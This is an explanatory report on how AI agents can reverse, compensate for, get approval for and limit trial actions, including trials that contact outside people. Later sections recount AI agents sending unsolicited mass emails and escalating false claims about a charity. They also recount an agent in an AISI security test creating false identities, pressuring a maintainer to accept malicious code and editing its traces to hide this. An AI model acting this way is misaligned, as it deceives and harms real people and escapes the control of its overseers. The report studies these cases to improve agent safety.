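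An agent compensates for a change by taking a second action to offset it, for example by cancelling a booking. Some residue usually remains, such as a fee, an hour of someone's time or a trace in the system. In one of the SQLite tests, the agent created a table that numbered its rows automatically, then deleted that table, leaving an empty internal table behind. That residue is harmless, and most principals would accept it.

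In other cases, what remains after an undo is a loss that somebody has to bear. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a way to agree in advance on how to settle such losses. Before the agent acts, its operator registers a contract that states what the agent may touch, how it will recover from a mistake, which losses are covered and how to calculate the payment. The operator also deposits enough money to cover the largest possible payment. If the agent deletes too many rows from a database, for example, it first restores a snapshot. The payment then depends on how many rows are still missing and how long the database was down.

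Recovery comes before payment so that the money only has to cover the damage that can't be repaired. If the agent paid first, someone would have to estimate the total damage before knowing how much of it was repairable.

In tests with a simulated database, the scheme reduced uncompensated harm by about 50% compared with permission checks and local recovery alone. The contracts run on a blockchain, but an ordinary escrow account, with a trusted company holding the deposit, covered exactly as much of the loss. The reduction therefore comes from agreeing on the terms and setting the money aside beforehand, and the blockchain matters only if the parties don't trust anyone to hold the deposit.

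Bindschaedler and colleagues' scheme excludes leaks of private data, irreversible transfers, damage to reputation and effects in the physical world. Capping the payment in the contract doesn't allow the scheme to cover leaks, because the cap limits what the operator pays but not the harm.

Compensation also has a place in the earlier calculation of whether a trial is worth its cost. Suppose a trial costs *a*, and the agent has to undo it with probability *u*. Undoing costs *k*, and with probability *f* it fails and leaves a further loss *M*. The expected cost is then

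*a* + *u*(*k* + *fM*)

Suppose the agent books the hall outright to see whether the booking goes through. Booking costs 2, and there is a 30% chance that the agent will later have to cancel, for a fee of 20. If the cancellation doesn't register, the institute also owes the full charge of 150. The expected cost is 10.25 if cancellations fail 5% of the time and 30.5 if they fail half the time. The limits calculated for the venue were 42 before a simulation and 19.8 after one, so 10.25 is below both, while 30.5 is below only the first. An agent that has never checked whether "Cancel booking" works doesn't know which expected cost applies. If the loss falls on other people, the same sum goes into *h* instead of *c*.

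### Preparing the undo before acting

An agent often can't work out how to reverse an action after taking it, because the action may have destroyed the information it needs. Once a command has deleted a database, nothing in the system shows what the database contained. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, deal with this by building every tool that changes something in three parts:

1. *Prepare* runs just before the action and saves whatever the undo will need. For a command that deletes a database, it saves the structure and all the rows.
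2. *Execute* makes the change.
3. *Reverse* is a complete script that restores the earlier state. The system can run it at any time until the agent's session is finished, and then it deletes the saved material.

CoAgent is meant for several agents that work on the same live system at once. It puts the agents in order at the start and tries to produce the result they would have reached by working one at a time in that order. If the second agent changes a setting before the first agent does, CoAgent runs a script that reverses the second agent's change, lets the first agent make its change, and then reapplies the second agent's. Because CoAgent undoes changes from the latest backwards, it doesn't have to overwrite later work with an old copy.

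Reversing a change doesn't correct information that others have already read. If an agent sets a test price in a shop and another agent quotes that price to a customer, restoring the old price doesn't correct the quote. When a change affects something that an agent later in the order has already read, CoAgent notifies that agent, which decides whether it needs to change its own work. A human customer with a wrong quote gets no notice. In five of 100 trials, the notified agent misjudged whether the notice mattered.

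Some actions, such as sending external mail or making a payment, cannot be undone. CoAgent marks the tools for these actions as unrecoverable and does not run them until every agent earlier in the order has finished, so that nothing those agents do can make the payment a mistake. An agent working alone can leave such actions until last, much as WebOperator delays destructive ones.

The rule of leaving irreversible steps until last suits a deposit better than an enquiry. The agent sends an enquiry to learn something before it goes on, so an answer that arrives after everything else is settled is no use. If the agent can't reverse or postpone a trial, it has to weigh the harm the trial might do.

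Lyu and colleagues say that an agent can produce a way to reverse almost every outside change it makes. In one test, CoAgent built 12 tools that changed a cluster of servers, and all 12 had a reverse script that ran. That seems to conflict with Waghmare and Sufi, who consider 57% of state-changing tools irreversible. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tools, since managing servers rarely involves writing to strangers. The standards also differ. CoAgent's reverse script has to restore the system's settings, whereas the third requirement also covers effects on people in the meantime. If an agent shuts down half the copies of a busy website as a trial, restarting them restores the settings but doesn't undo any error pages visitors saw.

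### Actions repeated after a restart

Agents that run for hours often save checkpoints, which are copies of their notes and progress, so that they can resume after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent to an earlier point but doesn't undo its effects on anyone else. Suppose the agent saves a checkpoint at 10:00, pays the venue's deposit at 10:05 and crashes at 10:06. When it resumes, its notes show a deposit still to pay, so it pays again. It may also send the events office a second enquiry. A language model is likely to word the second one differently, in which case a filter for identical messages won't catch it.

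Some actions can be repeated without harm. Lyu and colleagues distinguish changes that set a fixed value from changes that add to what is there. Setting the number of guests to 40 twice has the same result as setting it once, but submitting a booking twice can create two bookings.

The agent needs a record of its outside actions that the restart doesn't erase. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence, which records irreversible effects to limit what an agent may retry after a restore. The agent should write its entry before it acts, because it could crash after making a payment but before recording it. If the log then shows an intended payment with no result, the agent can't tell whether the money went out and has to check with the bank or in the venue's system, much as PUCCINI checked the print queue. Many payment services also let the sender attach a unique reference to a request,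 and ignore a second request with the same reference.

An agent that undoes a trial may keep a finding that is no longer true. Suppose it places a hold on a hall for a particular date, notes that the hall is free, and releases the hold. A week later the agent still has the note, but another group may have taken the date. The agent should therefore store the time and source of each finding, and mark the finding as out of date when it reverses the action that produced it.

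Few research systems seem to handle rollback well. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and call rollback the rarest capability for managing that information. Most of the work is on storing and retrieving information, and much less is on correcting or recovering it. The survey isn't exhaustive, but developers shouldn't assume that an off-the-shelf memory system can undo changes.

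### What to record and what to check

Before a trial, the agent should:

1. Save the current state of everything the trial will change, and confirm that the copy is readable. If it can't make a copy, it should treat the trial as irreversible.
2. Write down the exact undo, check that its own account may run it, and note any deadline, such as the last day for free cancellation. If a sandbox is available, it can rehearse the undo there.
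3. List who could see or act on the change before the undo. If the list includes an outsider, the agent can't count on exact restoration.
4. Enter the planned action and a unique reference in a log that a restart won't erase.

After the trial, it should:

1. Check with the outside system whether the action took place, and record the answer. It should do this before any retry.
2. Look for changes that other people have made since. If there are any, it should reverse only its own change, or leave things as they are and tell its principal.
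3. Run the undo, then check that its own change is gone and that everyone else's work is still there.
4. Look for residue, such as a fee, an automatic email or a lock, and pass on anything it can't clear.
5. Correct its own notes, and tell anyone who may have relied on the change.

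## When the agent should ask first

An agent can save a copy, rehearse the undo and start a log, and still have no permission to run the trial. Its accounts and cards nearly always let it do more than its principal has agreed to, because they work for purposes other than the one the principal had in mind. The institute gave its agent an email account to arrange a meeting, but the agent can use it to write to anyone. An agent with a saved card meant for hotel rooms can also use it to pay a venue's deposit.

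Trials make this gap harder to judge. The instruction "Book the hall" clearly allows the agent to book the hall it has chosen. It much less clearly allows a booking made to see whether the form works, and it can hardly be read as allowing test bookings at ten venues.

### When the instructions are silent

The institute has allowed its agent to write to venues but not to pay a deposit. Suppose it hasn't said whether the agent may place a hold. No principal can list every action in advance, so the agent has to infer whether this one is allowed.

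OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, tells the model to consider the purpose of the user's instructions as well as their wording. To avoid asking trivial questions, the model should assume that the user wants roughly what a reasonable person would want. But it may not pursue a goal that the instructions neither state nor logically require. In OpenAI's example, a user is having difficulties with a peer. The model can suggest ways to approach the peer, but it must not try to resolve the issue by messaging the peer itself. If the model can't tell what the user wants, it should limit the irreversible harm that a misunderstanding could cause.

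On this reading, the agent doesn't need to ask before opening the venue's price list, since any client who wants a hall would expect that. Placing a hold is different because it uses the institute's name and takes dates away from other people. As a rule of thumb, the agent should ask first if there is a realistic chance that the principal would be unpleasantly surprised to hear about the trial afterwards.

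The venue can't give permission on the institute's behalf. A button labelled "Free hold, no obligation" is evidence about the venue's terms, but it doesn't show that the institute wants a hold. Under OpenAI's rules, text from web pages and tools has no authority by default. The October 2025 edition allows some exceptions, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe as cases where following a tool's output fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

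### OpenAI's rules on scope

OpenAI added its rules on scope and side effects in September 2025, after it released ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can act on websites. OpenAI mentions no change to these rules in its notes on the August 2026 update, but it says it also made a few small changes that it doesn't list.

Under the first rule, the user and the agent must both understand which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. This scope can come from a product's design, such as a coding tool with an "auto-apply" setting, or from a conversation at the start of a task. OpenAI wants the agent to record the scope in a form that software can check, with fields for the permitted tools, maximum cost and end time. Every scope needs a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. If the agent delegates part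 of the work, the same limits apply to whoever does it.

The agent must stay within the scope even when leaving it seems to be in the user's interest. If it can't finish the task within the scope, or could do much better with a wider one, it has to ask. The agent may be right that a trial hold would save the institute from a failed meeting, and it can give that as a reason when it asks, but it still needs permission before placing the hold.

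In OpenAI's example of how to set a scope, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the assistant to book everything through a saved travel account. The assistant still sends one message before it starts, listing the flights, hotel and transfers, proposing a budget of $4,000, and saying that it will finish within 24 hours. The user can correct all of this at once, and the assistant doesn't have to ask again before each booking.

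The second rule covers side effects within the scope. The agent should keep them small, avoid irreversible ones where it can, and choose actions in proportion to the goal. OpenAI counts both sending an email and making a web request that contains sensitive data as side effects. Loading a page whose address contains a guest's name and passport number discloses them, which an agent running a trial may overlook if it thinks of loading a page as only reading.

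OpenAI also prefers changes the agent can reverse itself to changes the user would have to reverse. It suggests backing up the current state and completing a successful dry run before an irreversible step. If a user asks the agent to delete old promotional emails, the agent should offer to archive them instead and list the newsletters it proposes to unsubscribe from.

An agent must also treat its side effects as real, even if it thinks it is in a simulation, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. Mistaking the venue's website for a test site therefore doesn't excuse a risky trial.

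### Anthropic's preference for judgment

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has a similar purpose for the company's Claude models but takes a different approach. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote most of it, generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They compare Claude to an experienced professional whom an employer would trust to make decisions without a rigid checklist. Rules can't anticipate every situation, and following a rule where it doesn't serve its purpose can do harm.

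Askell and Carlsmith concede that rules have advantages. A rule-following model is predictable and harder to manipulate, and its violations are easier to spot. They think rules make the most sense when mistakes are severe, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when a model without firm commitments would invite manipulation.

This makes the two approaches more similar in practice than they first appear. An agent choosing between a calendar and a price list can use its judgment, because a mistake wastes only a few seconds. When the agent is considering sending confidential information to a stranger, all three reasons for having a rule could apply: the agent can't take the information back, it may underestimate the risk, and the stranger may have written the request to get the information.

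Both companies also see drawbacks in excessive caution. Askell and Carlsmith write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'", and OpenAI warns that a very narrow scope could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". OpenAI also wants agents to disrupt non-users as little as possible, and Askell and Carlsmith distinguish the principals Claude acts for from third parties whose interests it should still consider.

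These statements don't clearly cover the hardest cases for trials. OpenAI's two rules don't distinguish actions taken to learn something from other actions. Under them, an agent would choose an email over a hold, but they don't settle how much of a stranger's time an answer is worth, or whether permission to make one enquiry extends to twenty. An agent that relies on judgment faces the same questions with less guidance. A principal who cares about the answers should include them in the agent's scope, for example by allowing enquiries to at most three venues.

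Both companies say that their models don't always behave as described, so records of what agents do are also relevant.

### How people supervise agents now

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026. It analyzes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. It also uses data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions.

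To protect customers' privacy, no researcher read the calls in the API sample. Claude read each call in context and estimated, on scales from 1 to 10, how risky it was and how independently the agent was acting. It also judged whether a person was involved, whether the agent had any safeguards, and whether the action was irreversible.

By these estimates, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

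The 73% figure is probably too high. Anthropic checked Claude's ratings and found that its ratings of no human involvement were nearly always right, but that some calls it rated as having human involvement had none. Claude may also miss some involvement, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Claude can't see it. People were involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

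The 0.8% comes to about 8,000 actions in the sample alone. It is a share of calls, and one task can take many calls. An agent with an average mix of actions would do something irreversible about once every 125 calls. The rate may be higher for an agent that arranges meetings, which spends more of its time writing to people, because nearly half the calls in the sample came from software engineering, where an agent mostly reads files, edits them and runs tests. Some of the actions may also have been simulated, since Claude couldn't always distinguish real work from a test.

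In their draft ratings, Waghmare and Sufi class about a fifth of tools as irreversible, while Anthropic's figure is a share of uses rather than tools. Neither is a good estimate of how often a trial will turn out to be irreversible.

### Who stops the work

Across 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification on complex tasks more often than users interrupted it. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

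The reasons for stopping are more informative than the totals:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
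| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

When Claude stopped, it was to offer a choice of approaches more than a third of the time, and to request approval only about a ninth of the time. Offering a choice is often a better use of someone's attention than asking for approval. Someone who has to choose between an enquiry and a hold will think about the difference, but can say yes to "Place hold?" without considering an enquiry.

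Anthropic cautions that Claude may have stopped at the wrong moments or asked unnecessary questions, and that product features may have prompted some of the stops. Claude also sorted the reasons for stopping into these groups. The figures are encouraging because they show that an agent can ask more often when work gets harder, but they don't show that it asks before the actions that most need a question.

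### What asking costs

Asking takes time, and the plan can fail while the agent waits. In the meeting case, suppose there is a 5% chance each day that someone else will take the dates. With the earlier figures (a 70% chance that the venue is available, and a gain of 60 over the hotel), waiting a day for approval reduces the expected gain by about 0.7 × 0.05 × 60 = 2.1, even if the institute then says yes.

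Asking can still be worthwhile. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the institute would object to a trial, and that running the trial against its wishes would cause a loss of 60. A request that someone reads carefully avoids an average loss of 0.1 × 60 = 6, which is more than 2.1. If the person reads only one request in four and approves the rest automatically, the average loss avoided falls to 1.5 and asking is no longer worth the wait.

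An agent should use this calculation only for trials that are already within its scope. Outside that scope it has to ask, however long the answer takes. If people have stopped reading its requests, it should send fewer and better ones. Skipping the request would avoid the delay, but nobody would catch the one trial in ten that the institute doesn't want.

To estimate how many requests different policies would produce, Waghmare and Sufi replayed recordings of 2,158 agent runs from two benchmarks and counted the points where each policy would have made the agent stop to ask. Their suggested policy lets an agent act freely when an action has no effect, and act and then notify someone when it can restore things exactly. For compensable actions, the agent should ask or use a budget that someone has approved in advance. It should ask about every action that would be hard to recover from, and it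 should never take an irreversible one without explicit authorisation.

They replayed a simpler version, which had no budget. It left restorable actions to the user's existing settings and asked about everything above that class. It also had a guard that treated any outgoing message as irreversible once the agent had read data, unless the recipient was on an approved list. The guard was included because someone can plant instructions in a web page or email to make an agent send out private information. The benchmarks' designers had planted such instructions in 949 of the recorded runs, and the other 1,209 were ordinary.

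| Policy | Requests in the 1,209 ordinary runs | Average per run | Hostile actions stopped for approval, of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 0.90 | 9 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 1,895 | 1.57 | 18 |
| Ask by reversibility, with the guard | 1,904 | 1.57 | 29 |

The reversibility policy would have required the agent to ask about roughly 22% of the calls in ordinary runs. That is about 1.57 requests per run, so someone who gives an agent 20 such tasks a day would get about 31 requests. Only 119 of the 770 successful ordinary runs would have finished without a request. The high-severity policy would have required far fewer requests, but it would have missed 20 of the 29 hostile actions.

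Saving a copy of a file before editing it means the edit can be undone, so it should in principle reduce the number of requests. In the ordinary runs, it would have removed one request out of 1,904, because very few of the recorded actions were edits to private files that a copy could protect.

The replay only counted the requests the agent would have made. Nobody had to answer them, and an actual refusal would have changed what the agent did next. All the runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model. The policy would have stopped all 29 hostile actions, but these were selected cases, and stopping 11 of them depended on treating a web page visit as a way for information to leak out. Without that assumption, it would have stopped 18, the same number as asking before every action that writes.

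### Approvals that nobody reads

Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, but people often turn this off. In Anthropic's data, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

This could mean that people get tired of approving things. Anthropic's more favourable explanation is that experienced users stop checking every action and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work between one message from the user and the next stop.) People who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more corrections. Measuring approval fatigue would also require knowing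 how carefully people read the requests they approve, which none of these figures shows.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anything safer. The company sells these agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its evidence supports the narrower claim that many people who use a coding agent a lot won't keep approving each step.

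Watching an agent and interrupting it works well for code, because a programmer can review a change before releasing it, but works badly for a trial that takes effect immediately. If the agent emails a venue, for example, the email will already have arrived by the time a person notices. So a principal can reasonably let an agent read, simulate and edit drafts under light supervision, but still require it to ask before sending anything to an outsider for the first time.

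The agent can ask for much of the routine approval at the start. The institute could approve up to three enquiries, list the venues, and set aside 50 for cancellation fees. The agent would then have to ask again only when a trial raised something the institute hadn't considered, and with fewer requests, someone would be more likely to read each one.

### A request for the meeting

Suppose the venue's terms allow an outside caterer only if the manager agrees, and the client has to name the caterer and give a reason. The reason is that one guest needs kosher food, which the venue's kitchen can't supply. The institute has allowed the agent to write to venues, but it hasn't said whether the agent may pass on information about guests. The agent could ask about the dates alone without further permission. For the full enquiry it should ask first, and attach a draft of the email to a request like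 this one:

| Item | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Trial | Send the attached email to the venue's events office. It asks whether the hall is free on 4 and 5 May and whether the named caterer may bring a kosher meal for one guest. |
| Why this needs your approval | You have allowed emails to venues. You haven't said whether they may mention a guest's dietary needs. |
| What the answer will show | Whether the venue can host the meeting. If the dates or the caterer are refused, I will recommend the hotel. |
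| What it won't show | Whether the dates will still be free when we book. |
| Who is affected | The events staff, who will spend a few minutes on it. Also the guest, because staff may infer their religion. The email leaves out the guest's name, but staff could identify them at the meeting. |
| How to undo it | I can't recall the email. I can withdraw the question and ask the office to delete the message, but staff may already have read it. |
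| Limits | One email to one address, sent by noon on Thursday. No hold, no payment and no follow-up. |
| Your options | Send it as drafted, ask only about the dates for now, or send nothing. |
| If you don't reply by then | I will ask only about the dates, which you have already allowed. |

With the second option, the venue never needs to know about the guest if the dates are taken. But the events office may have to deal with two emails, and the institute will wait longer for a full answer. The institute is better placed than the agent to decide, because it knows the guest and can ask them.

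If the agent asked only "May I contact the venue?", the request would be quicker to read, but the agent would be asking for permission it already has and leaving out the one detail the institute might object to. Someone at the institute would probably say yes, and the agent might then take that as approval to mention the guest.

Approval of the full request covers only the attached draft. If the venue replies that it also needs the guest's name, the agent has to ask again.

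## Trials that contact other people

Once the institute approves the email, the agent sends it to the events office. Although the agent is running a trial, the person who opens the email sees a customer's question, which takes as much work to answer as any other.

### What a message does to the person who reads it

Answering takes time. Suppose the events manager needs 15 minutes to check the diary, talk to the kitchen and write back. An agent can write to twenty venues in seconds. The venues would then spend five hours between them on one meeting, and at least nineteen of them would get nothing for it. If each venue has a 70% chance of being able to host the meeting, an agent that writes to one venue at a time needs about 1.4 enquiries on average, or 21 minutes of other people's work. That is slower for the institute, but even three enquiries sent together would find a suitable hall 97%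 of the time. (This assumes that the venues' chances are independent. They wouldn't be if a trade fair had filled every hall in town.)

The recipient of a message also learns something about the principal. If the agent explains that the meeting is about a merger with another institute, the events manager learns of the merger, and may be hosting the other institute's staff next week. A manager who learns that the institute can't change its dates also has less reason to offer a discount.

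The manager may start to plan around the meeting. Forty people for two days is a good booking for a small venue, so the manager might ask two staff to keep those days free, or tell the next caller that the dates will probably be taken. This can happen even if the enquiry doesn't commit the institute to anything.

It is worse if the agent writes something untrue. Suppose it suspects that the venue charges organisations more than families, so it writes again, posing as a family planning a birthday party. The manager then draws up a menu for a party that won't happen. If the manager later works out what happened, the institute's real enquiry will look suspect too.

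### Emails from invented customers

Researchers caused most of these problems by email in 2021, without a language-model agent. Teixeira, Mayer and Acar, computer scientists at Princeton University and Radboud University, wanted to know how websites handled two privacy laws, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act. Both laws give people rights over the data organisations hold about them, but few websites publish how they handle requests made under these laws. The team sampled websites from a ranking of popular sites and lists of companies that track users across the web. An automated system then searched for each site's contact address and estimated how likely the address was to be correct.

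The system used that estimate to decide what to send. If its confidence was low, it sent nothing. If it was higher, the system sent a request that described the study. In one such email, to the website druid.dk, the team introduced themselves as researchers at Princeton University and asked whether the site implemented either law. If confidence was higher still, the system sent one or more emails that imitated enquiries from ordinary users in different places.

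The imitation enquiries that caused the trouble came from invented people, at internet domains the team had set up for the study. According to MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*, they mentioned neither Princeton nor research. They asked how the site handled privacy requests and ended with a deadline. Domain Name Wire reported that many site owners read them as a veiled threat. Some recipients feared an investigation or a lawsuit.

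The team stopped sending emails on 15 December 2021 and, after complaints, decided not to resume. Mayer, who led the study, wrote that he had read every message sent to the team and was dismayed that the emails had come across as security risks or legal threats. He apologised and took responsibility. The team then emailed the recipients again to identify the study and tell them to disregard the first message. On 31 December it deleted all the responses, so any work people had put into replying was wasted.

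Princeton's ethics board had decided beforehand that the study wasn't research on human subjects, since it concerned website policies and the emails didn't ask for personal information. In a message preserved by The Mail Archive, one critic objected that there is a person behind every website and that the study had enrolled those people without their consent. The critic is right when it comes to judging harm, because the harm came from what the recipients believed, while the board had based its decision on what the researchers would collect.

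Teixeira and colleagues also wrote that they knew of no adverse consequences for a website that didn't reply. But a site owner who thought a stranger was preparing to sue couldn't tell that the email was safe to ignore, because the researchers had hidden that it was part of a study.

*Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that the study may have harmed people who never received an email by making it harder for them to exercise their privacy rights. This could happen if staff who have dealt with a fake request become more suspicious of real ones.

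### Automated calls to businesses

Google makes automated enquiries openly and publishes rules for them. A customer who wants a haircut or a particular toy can ask Google to phone nearby businesses. Google tells businesses that it may call to book an appointment, ask about a restaurant's waiting time, confirm prices and availability, or check opening hours and stock. It calls only for customers in the United States, excluding Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. It records the calls, avoids late nights and early mornings, and limits how often it calls for the same information, but doesn't say what the limit is.

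Each call begins with an announcement that an automated system from Google is calling on a user's behalf, according to TechSpot's *Hate calling businesses?*. A business can opt out by telling the caller to stop or by changing a setting in its Google profile, though Google may still occasionally call manually to confirm the business's details. Google says that when it calls to check opening hours for its own purposes, it calls only businesses whose public numbers are meant for calls from the general public.

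Google has added two more ways to make such calls. In September 2026 it released Call for Me, an experimental feature for some Pixel 11 phone owners. Lilly (2026), in *Google's Gemini Can Call Businesses And Wait On Hold*, reported that Gemini, Google's AI assistant, introduces itself as an AI speaking for the user, and that the user can follow a live transcript and take over. The assistant dials from the user's number and needs approval to share personal information, according to The Indian Express' *Google’s Gemini AI assistant can now call businesses for you*. In November, Southern (2026), in *Google's Ask Maps Starts Finding Appointments & Calling Businesses*, reported that the chatbot in Google Maps had begun calling local businesses.

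Google's opt-out rules cover requests made through Search or Maps, so they presumably apply to the chatbot, but they don't mention Call for Me. A business that wants to avoid those calls can't recognise them by the number, because each comes from a different customer's phone.

These rules do more to prevent deception than to limit the number of calls. For a price check, Google calls several businesses near the customer, most of which won't get the job. PYMNTS's *New Invoca Study Finds Pricing Request Phone Calls From Google’s AI Surged* reports that businesses gave no price in 48% of the calls they answered. The figure needs some caution because Invoca sells software for handling business calls and has a commercial interest in the subject. Businesses most often gave no price in trades such as plumbing and pest control, where staff explained that they have to visit before they can give an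 estimate. That explanation is easy to believe, and an agent that kept track of the answers would soon stop phoning plumbers for prices.

An opt-out also leaves work for the business, which has to find the setting or take at least one call before it can refuse. Refusing Google's calls doesn't stop anyone else's, and The Indian Express notes that Meta's agents can phone businesses too.

### Thank-you emails nobody asked for

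AI Village is a public experiment run by Sage, a non-profit. Its AI agents have their own computers, email accounts and a group chat, and the organisers give them a new goal every so often. On 22 December 2025, the goal was to do as many acts of kindness as possible by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

*Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), an account by the organisers, AI Digest, reports that the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to software developers and educators. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote most of the account, which includes a warning that it may contain mistakes. According to the account, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 157 acts on Christmas Day. At that point the agents had one confirmed positive reply, from a chair-caning business.

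Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the experiment's logs to reconstruct one of the emails. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, at an address it had found in the records of a software project. It then checked that the number of messages in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59 and declared the act complete. The goal depended on whether Pike appreciated the email, but he was furious, which the Sent folder couldn't show.

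The agent signed its email to Pike with the name of its model, and the email ended with a notice that he was dealing with an AI system. Knowing that a message comes from an AI lets a recipient judge it correctly, but it doesn't give them a reason to want the message.

Two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, also complained. The organisers told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. When the agents began preparing unrequested contributions to software projects instead, the organisers banned those too.

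Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied to Willison that the emails had probably wasted very little time, but that the reception was "more negative than we would have predicted". He may be right about the time, since a thank-you note takes a minute to read. An agent that estimates *h* from reading time alone would also underestimate how negatively people react.

The organisers had already seen a worse batch of emails. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained false claims, and only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

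Some of the false claims began with a real reply. The agents offered the charity Heifer International a tool they had built for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and Heifer turned them down twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. Over dozens of emails, the claim grew until Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, even though Opus's own notes recorded the rejection.

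The meeting agent could go wrong in the same way. If the events manager writes, "We'd have to look into the caterer," and the agent shortens this to "caterer OK" in its notes, the next email to the caterer will contain a false statement about the venue. The agent should save the manager's exact words and check any later claim against them. Google takes a similar precaution with its own calls, marking any resulting change to a business's public details as pending until it has reviewed the change.

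Willison thinks contacting a stranger should always be a human decision. The institute can meet that standard by approving each email, but that seems unnecessary for a simple question about dates. A venue publishes its address because it wants enquiries about its hall, whereas Pike's address appeared in project records for a different reason. The AI Village rule would be too strict for the meeting, since it would stop the agent from sending any venue a first enquiry.

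### False identities in a security test

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a routine test of hacking ability. Agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

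In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. It also sent other people messages and files to persuade them to run harmful code. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, although it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

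Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the unsanctioned actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor estimate of the chance that a run goes wrong, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse in hacking. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. Nobody had told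 the agents to leave real people alone. AISI writes that it hadn't been clear before that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

AISI doesn't know when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed the people were part of a fictional test, and the evidence from its analysis so far is mixed. The answer would help explain the agents' behaviour, but the maintainer faced the same pressure either way. An agent that is honest only with people it believes are real can deceive a real person by mistake, so agents should be honest with anyone who might be real.

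In most of these actions, the agents were trying to complete the challenge rather than learn whether a step would work, so the actions weren't strictly trials. They are relevant because an agent looking for a workable plan can come to treat people as another option to try. The institute's agent would face a milder form of the same pressure if its only instruction were to book this venue and the venue was full. The institute can reduce that pressure by telling the agent that "the venue can't host us" is an acceptable result.

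AISI plans three changes to its tests:

- It will justify internet access case by case and control it more finely.
- It will monitor tests as they run. In July its general security monitoring noticed unusual traffic only after the agents had acted, though AISI then stopped all the runs within about an hour.
- It will design tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its remit, and check that each task can be solved in the intended way.

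AISI concludes that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing to respect its limits. AI Village relied on an instruction. Willison at first thought that disabling the agents' email accounts would have been better, but he changed his mind because an agent with an open web browser could register for a new account elsewhere. The institute should therefore tell its agent whom it may contact and also restrict its mail and web access so that it can't easily contact anyone else.

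### An acceptable enquiry

The enquiry has to be within the agent's scope, and the agent should ask only what it needs to know and can't look up. The recipient should also be someone who handles such questions, a condition that would have been enough to rule out the thank-you emails.

Everything in the enquiry should be true, including what the recipient will naturally infer. A request for a price implies that the sender might buy, so the agent shouldn't ask for a quote from a venue the institute has already ruled out. The agent can still withhold information, such as the institute's budget or the fact that the recipient is its first choice.

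The recipient should be able to see who is asking, on whose behalf, and whether the sender is an AI. The agent should also name a person at the institute, because a recipient who doubts the message needs some way to check it. An email that meets these conditions can be short:

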